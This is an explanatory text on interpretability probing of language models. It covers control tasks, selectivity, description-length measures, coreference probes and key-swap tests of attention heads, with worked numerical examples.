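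*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) reports that the same-object signal weakens as patches get further apart, even for objects of the same size. The signal weakened for linear, bilinear and more complex probes, but never fell to zero. A probe's overall accuracy therefore depends on the mix of distances in the test, so researchers should report accuracy separately for each distance range.

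### Control tasks and selectivity

Probes can also succeed by memorising words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how easily this happens by training probes on real labels and on random ones. They used vectors from ELMo, a language model that isn't a transformer.

One real task was to predict each word's part of speech. The matching control task randomly gave each vocabulary word one of the 45 possible tags and kept that tag the same in every sentence, so a probe could do well only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Another real task was to find the word that a given word grammatically depends on. Its control task randomly gave each vocabulary word one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

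Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Task | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Part of speech | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Large hidden layer | Part of speech | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small hidden layer | Part of speech | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Bilinear | Dependency | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear with dropout | Dependency | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
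| Large hidden layer | Dependency | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The part-of-speech probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but those with a hidden layer could memorise far more. Even the bilinear probe scored 82.4% on random behaviour. Dropout, which blanks out random inputs during training, reduced this to 73.7% without lowering accuracy on the real task, but it didn't reliably help the probes with hidden layers. For keys with 128 entries, a full matrix B contains 16,384 numbers, so a probe trained on a few hundred texts should also use a B of limited rank.

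Hewitt and Liang's control doesn't transfer directly to coreference, which is a relation between two mentions in a particular text. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that these control tasks are unsuitable when word identity doesn't determine the real label. Memorising words can't help a probe on the swapped texts about Ruth and Anna, because "Ruth" and the later "pilot" corefer in one version and not in the other. But in natural text, some pairs of words corefer much more often than others, so a suitable control would give each pair a random label that stays the same throughout.

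Probes also need a control for position. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The same controls would work for keys if they used pairs of positions instead of single positions.

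A selective probe might still rely on position or surrounding words, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that vectors genuinely encode the property. Low selectivity can also mislead. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but other experiments in the same paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task may be nothing like natural language.

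### Counting the effort a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. They imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the vectors, and count the bits required. The simpler of their two methods works as follows:

1. Send a small first portion of the labels without using a probe. With two possible labels, each costs one bit.
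2. Train a probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next portion. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
3. Repeat with larger and larger portions, then add up the cost.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of keys. Encoding the first 100 labels takes 100 bits. If the probe then gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 for the next 100 pairs and 0.95 for the remaining 800, encoding those labels takes about 32 and 59 bits. The total is about 191 bits, compared with 1,000 for guessing. A probe that needed far more examples to reach 0.95 would have a higher total, even if its final accuracy was the same.

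In ELMo's lowest layer, where vectors don't depend on context, probe accuracy was higher on the control task (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But the control labels took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones, so description length correctly showed that the real task was easier to learn.

Voita and Titov also tested coreference between pairs of phrases. They compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. In the first of these layers, the trained model reached 92.9% accuracy with a description length of 51 kilobits, and the random one reached 90.7% with 65 kilobits. The word vectors alone gave 89.9%, so most of the accuracy must come from wording or an uneven mix of labels. With their other method of measuring description length, the trained model had a smaller advantage in the first layer (50.3 versus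 54.5 kilobits) and a slight disadvantage in the second (56.8 versus 54.3).

### What a coreference probe found in hidden states

Besides comparing raw hidden states, Sorodoc and colleagues trained a probe to find the antecedents of pronouns, using hidden states from two language models, TransformerXL and an LSTM (an older type of network). The probe passed the last-layer hidden states of a pronoun and the 60 tokens before it through the same learned layer. It then took the dot product of the pronoun's transformed vector with each of the others and picked the token with the highest product. Any token in any of the pronoun's antecedents counted as correct.

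| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Most similar hidden state, LSTM | 41.7 |
| Most similar hidden state, TransformerXL | 48.5 |
| Nearest annotated entity | 56.1 |
| Nearest token with the same form | 61.3 |
| Trained probe, LSTM | 64.8 |
| Trained probe, TransformerXL | 75.9 |

Raw similarity did worse than either simple rule, but training on only 4,949 pronouns raised TransformerXL's accuracy by 27 percentage points. So its hidden states contained much more information about antecedents than raw similarity showed.

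The probe beat the form-matching rule by almost 15 points, so it didn't rely on wording alone. Its accuracy fell to 49.1% when the window also contained the same pronoun referring to someone else, though on average only 20.3% of the pronouns in these windows were correct. Grammar could still explain part of the probe's advantage, because it had learned to match gender and number.

Sorodoc and colleagues trained another probe to bring coreferring pronouns together across whole documents and scored the result with the silhouette coefficient,

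(b − a)/max(a, b).

Here a is a pronoun's average distance to other pronouns with the same referent, and b is its average distance to pronouns that refer to the closest other entity. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated clusters, and a score below 0.25 usually counts as no clustering. TransformerXL scored −0.08 before training and 0.03 after. In documents where different entities shared a pronoun, it scored −0.13 before training and 0.01 after.

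Vectors can therefore contain readable information about reference without clustering by entity across a document, even in a space that training has adapted for this purpose. The same might be true of keys.

### Controls for a probe of keys

The matched texts make several comparison probes easy to interpret. If the labels are balanced, probes without access to the model's contextual information should do no better than chance:

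| Input to the comparison probe | Expected accuracy on the matched texts |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of the two tokens | 50% |
| Positions of the two tokens | 50% |
| Rank of the name and rank of the job's clause | 50%, if half the texts reverse the order of the jobs |
| Keys from a randomly initialised model | Probably close to 50%, but not guaranteed |

Reversing the jobs in half of the texts is essential. In texts like "Ruth is the pilot and Anna is the surgeon", the first name always goes with the first job, so a probe could score 100% by matching names and jobs by their order. Even then, ruling out order of introduction requires the comparison between the texts about Ruth and Clara.

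The random model should keep the trained embeddings and have random weights everywhere else. Its attention still mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, so its keys could reflect word order without the model having learned anything about reference. This baseline can be strong. In Hewitt and Liang's tests, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors, compared with 97.2% from ELMo's first trained layer.

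For natural text, *Excess Separability* (2026) suggests a stricter standard, which pairs a random-label control with the strongest classifier researchers can build from surface differences between the groups. For coreference, that classifier should see both words, their distance and grammatical roles, and the surrounding words, and the key probe should beat it. This can be harder than beating random labels. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), probes on all five models beat shuffled labels, but the paper reports that probes on only three models beat a classifier using just the text's words across most layers.

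As in the search for heads, the test texts should contain names, descriptions and sentence templates that didn't occur in training. If the later "pilot" contains a faint copy of the word "Ruth", a probe could learn this particular match and fail with any new name. Holding out names would reveal this. The two versions of an item must both be in the training set or both in the test set.

A probe can pass this kind of test. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) tested probes for moral content on sentence constructions absent from training. The probes scored 0.85 using hidden states, compared with 0.60 for a classifier that used only the words.

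Researchers should then train the same probe on the head's queries and values, and on hidden states reduced to the size of a key. Nikoulina and colleagues argue that if the vectors are the same size and the probes have the same capacity, differences in performance reflect the vectors. A full hidden state wouldn't be a fair comparison, because it usually contains much more information than the key.

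A random projection can reduce the dimension of the hidden state without using the labels. If the probe reaches 80% accuracy on keys but only 65% on the projected hidden states, W_K has preserved information about reference better than a random matrix would. If it reaches 80% on both, there is no sign that the head selects this information. Higher accuracy on values than on keys would suggest that the head mainly passes the information on and uses it less to decide where to attend.

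A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success. *Excess Separability* notes that a negative result from a linear probe shows only that the property isn't linearly readable at the place tested. A bilinear probe can detect more kinds of relation, but it can still miss a complicated one or fail because it was trained on too few examples.

### Swapping the component the probe found

Even a probe that passes all these controls doesn't show that the head uses the information the probe decodes. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe had perfect accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a probe for true and false statements. Suppressing the features closest to the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour about a third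 as often as suppressing features chosen partly by how active they were.

One way to test use is to remove the probe's directions and see whether performance falls, an approach that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) attributes to Elazar and colleagues. For attention, swapping is more specific because it predicts where the attention should go. Lee and colleagues' exchange of parts of two keys can be adapted for this:

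1. Find texts in which a later token attends mainly to one of two mentions with different referents. For example, after "The pilot arrived and the surgeon left", a sentence beginning with "Ruth" might attend to "pilot" more than to "surgeon".
2. Take the directions that the probe uses, such as the columns of A.
3. Swap the parts of the keys of "pilot" and "surgeon" that lie along these directions.
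4. Recompute attention and measure how much of it moves from "pilot" to "surgeon".
5. Repeat the swap with random components of the same rank.

If the probe used keys from before rotation, the swap should also happen before rotation, so that each key still gets the rotation for its own position. The texts should not be ones the probe was trained on.

Lee and colleagues first tried their swap on the heads they had trained on an artificial task. Swapping the components for both known properties moved all of the attention to the other token, while swapping random components of the same rank had much less effect. The procedure can therefore detect information that a head uses.

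Researchers should match the random component to the probe's in rank and also scale the random changes to the same length as the probe's. A random component with 4 of 128 dimensions contains on average only 3% of the squared difference between two keys. The probe's component may contain much more, so swapping it could move more attention simply because it changes the keys more. Another useful comparison would be to swap the component found by a probe trained to predict order index, especially if its directions overlap with those for the referent.

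If swapping two keys' components along a probe's direction doesn't move attention from one mention to the other, the probe may have found the wrong direction. Suppose the first entry of a key encodes the referent plus some noise, and the second contains the same noise. A probe can cancel the noise by subtracting the second entry from the first, so it learns the direction (1, −1), although the referent affects only the first entry. With keys (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the query (3, 0), the scores are 3 and −3. The swap changes the keys to (0, 1) and (0, −1), so both scores become 0. The head then attends equally to both mentions instead of switching between them, even though it uses the referent.

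Researchers can check for this by shifting the keys by the difference between average keys, as Oh and Demberg did for binding IDs. In this example, if the noise averages out, that difference lies along the first entry, and swapping the keys' components along it reverses the scores.
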